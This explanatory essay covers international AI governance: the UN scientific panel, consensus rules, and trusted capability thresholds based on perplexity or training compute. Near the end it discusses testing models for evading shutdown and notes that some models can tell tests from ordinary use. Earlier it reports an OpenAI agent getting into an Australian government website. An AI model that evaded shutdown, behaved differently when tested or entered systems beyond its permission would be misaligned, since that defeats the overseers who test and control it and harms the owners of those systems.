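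Lovelace warned against authoritarian influence. Two of the Panel's 40 members are American and two are Chinese. All members serve in a personal capacity, although a scientist who lives under an authoritarian government may not feel free to contradict it. The Panel's main protection is that no government approves its findings. If the United States demanded line-by-line approval to protect its sovereignty, it would gain a veto over the text, but so would China and Russia, which would increase authoritarian influence.

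"Consensus minus one" is a compromise between requiring every country's approval and requiring none. The OECD's anti-bribery convention uses this rule for its country assessments, as a former OECD official explains in IPS Journal, so no single country, including the one under assessment, can block the text. On an AI panel, the rule would stop the United States or China from blocking a finding about its own companies without support, but either would need only one ally to do so.

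Lovelace was partly right about transparency. The UN held an open competition for places on the Panel, but it has not published the members' declarations of interests. Critics in Europe share that complaint.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, offered an alternative at the Security Council. He argued that international bodies should help countries build their own expertise, because nobody can govern a technology they do not understand, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. That is a good reason to have informed national regulators, but an odd reason to oppose a scientific panel, whose job is to help governments understand AI. National expertise also does little to protect a country's websites from foreign AI agents. Australia's prime minister said in September that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government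 website, and Australian rules on domestic developers would not have prevented this.

Supporters of an international institution have adjusted to American distrust of the UN. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, prefers a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN but is open to other options, so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of the UN's name, DCNews reports. Norway's prime minister looks to the G7 and to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which Britain plans to centre on AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The United States and China have discussed a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. The United States evidently accepts some international arrangements if it helps to design them and keeps the final decision.

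### The case for two separate bodies

The American objection raises the question of whether one panel can serve both scientists and governments. Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024 that it could not. A panel gains governments' support by including many of them and covering what each cares about, but this slows its work and gives them more to disagree on. A small group of independent scientists can work quickly and use unpublished company data, but governments that had no part in the work may not accept the result.

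They therefore wanted the UN to run a slow, broad assessment with member states, and independent academics to write a separate yearly report on advanced AI. The yearly report would have a permanent home, and they compared three candidates:

- The network of national AI safety institutes had technical knowledge and contacts with companies, but it represented few countries.
- The OECD had experience of yearly expert reports, but much of the world saw it as a club of rich nations.
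- The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was more inclusive but had less secure funding.

Governments followed only half of this advice, because they left both panels to scientists. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led process at the UN could dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving states. The September brief dealt directly with loss of control, which is evidence against the first concern. The American vote fits the second, but the United States opposes AI governance at the UN in general and might have voted no on any design.

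The argument for keeping a fast, independent report is convincing, but the argument for adding an IPCC-style process is weaker because AI changes so quickly. Pouget and colleagues themselves admitted that the IPCC model might be too ambitious. States could get some of the same benefit with less effort by agreeing on the questions and leaving the answers to scientists. A minister who had asked a panel whether incident reports reduce harm would find it harder to dismiss the answer as irrelevant. Governments already help set the scope of each assessment by the IPCC's biodiversity counterpart, although they also approve its summary.

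Two panels can also check each other, but only if they are separate enough to disagree. Pouget and colleagues recommended that the panels share some experts and staff, but warned against too much entanglement. Bengio heads one panel and jointly heads the other, which makes them more entangled than they need to be. But if the panels did disagree, governments could choose whichever finding suited them. The panels could limit this by publishing a short joint note whenever their estimates differ, explaining whether they used different evidence, asked different questions or weighed errors differently.

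### Thresholds and the dispute over perplexity

A rule with a threshold needs a number that companies, governments and scientists all trust. In late 2026, two leading developers disagreed publicly about what to measure. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

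Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models process text in small pieces called tokens and assign a probability to each possible next token. If the probabilities a model gives to the correct tokens have a geometric mean of 1 in 16, its perplexity is 16. Better models have lower scores, so a limit on capability would set a minimum score. Perplexity is useful to a regulator because it takes little computation and gives a single figure for any model whose probabilities are available.

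Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Such training can make an agent more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a company could respect the limit and still build a more dangerous system.

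Raw perplexity scores can mislead because they depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose that two models predict a whole passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,333. If the first has a perplexity of 16, the second has a perplexity of about 8, because the same uncertainty is spread over more tokens. Under a rule based on raw perplexity, the second model would count as far more advanced. Regulators could correct for this by measuring prediction per character, but they would also have to choose the test text and keep it secret so that developers could not train on it.

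The existing alternative is to count the computing operations used in training. According to GCSP, the EU's presumption of systemic risk starts at 10²⁵ operations, South Korea and China use reference points of roughly 10²⁶, and the think tank Strategic Foresight Group has proposed an international band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore exceed only the EU's threshold. Auditors can check these figures if companies keep honest records, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes a weaker one as methods improve. If developers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. Strategic Foresight Group wants regulators to review the band as algorithms improve and to also consider a model's demonstrated capabilities.

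None of these numbers would measure whether a model can evade shutdown, so somebody would have to test for that directly. Rare behaviour takes many attempts to detect. If a model evades shutdown in 1% of attempts, testers need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it does so in one attempt in 10,000, they need about 30,000. These figures assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, which may not be true because some models can tell the difference.

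OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in which measure a rule uses, since each knows how its own models would score. That is a reason to have people outside the companies compare the measures. A panel could check each proposed measure against secret tests of the behaviour the rule is meant to prevent, and report how often the measure missed a dangerous model or caught a harmless one. It could repeat the comparison with each generation of models and warn governments when a threshold had stopped working. Legislators would still choose the threshold, because they have to decide which error they would rather risk.
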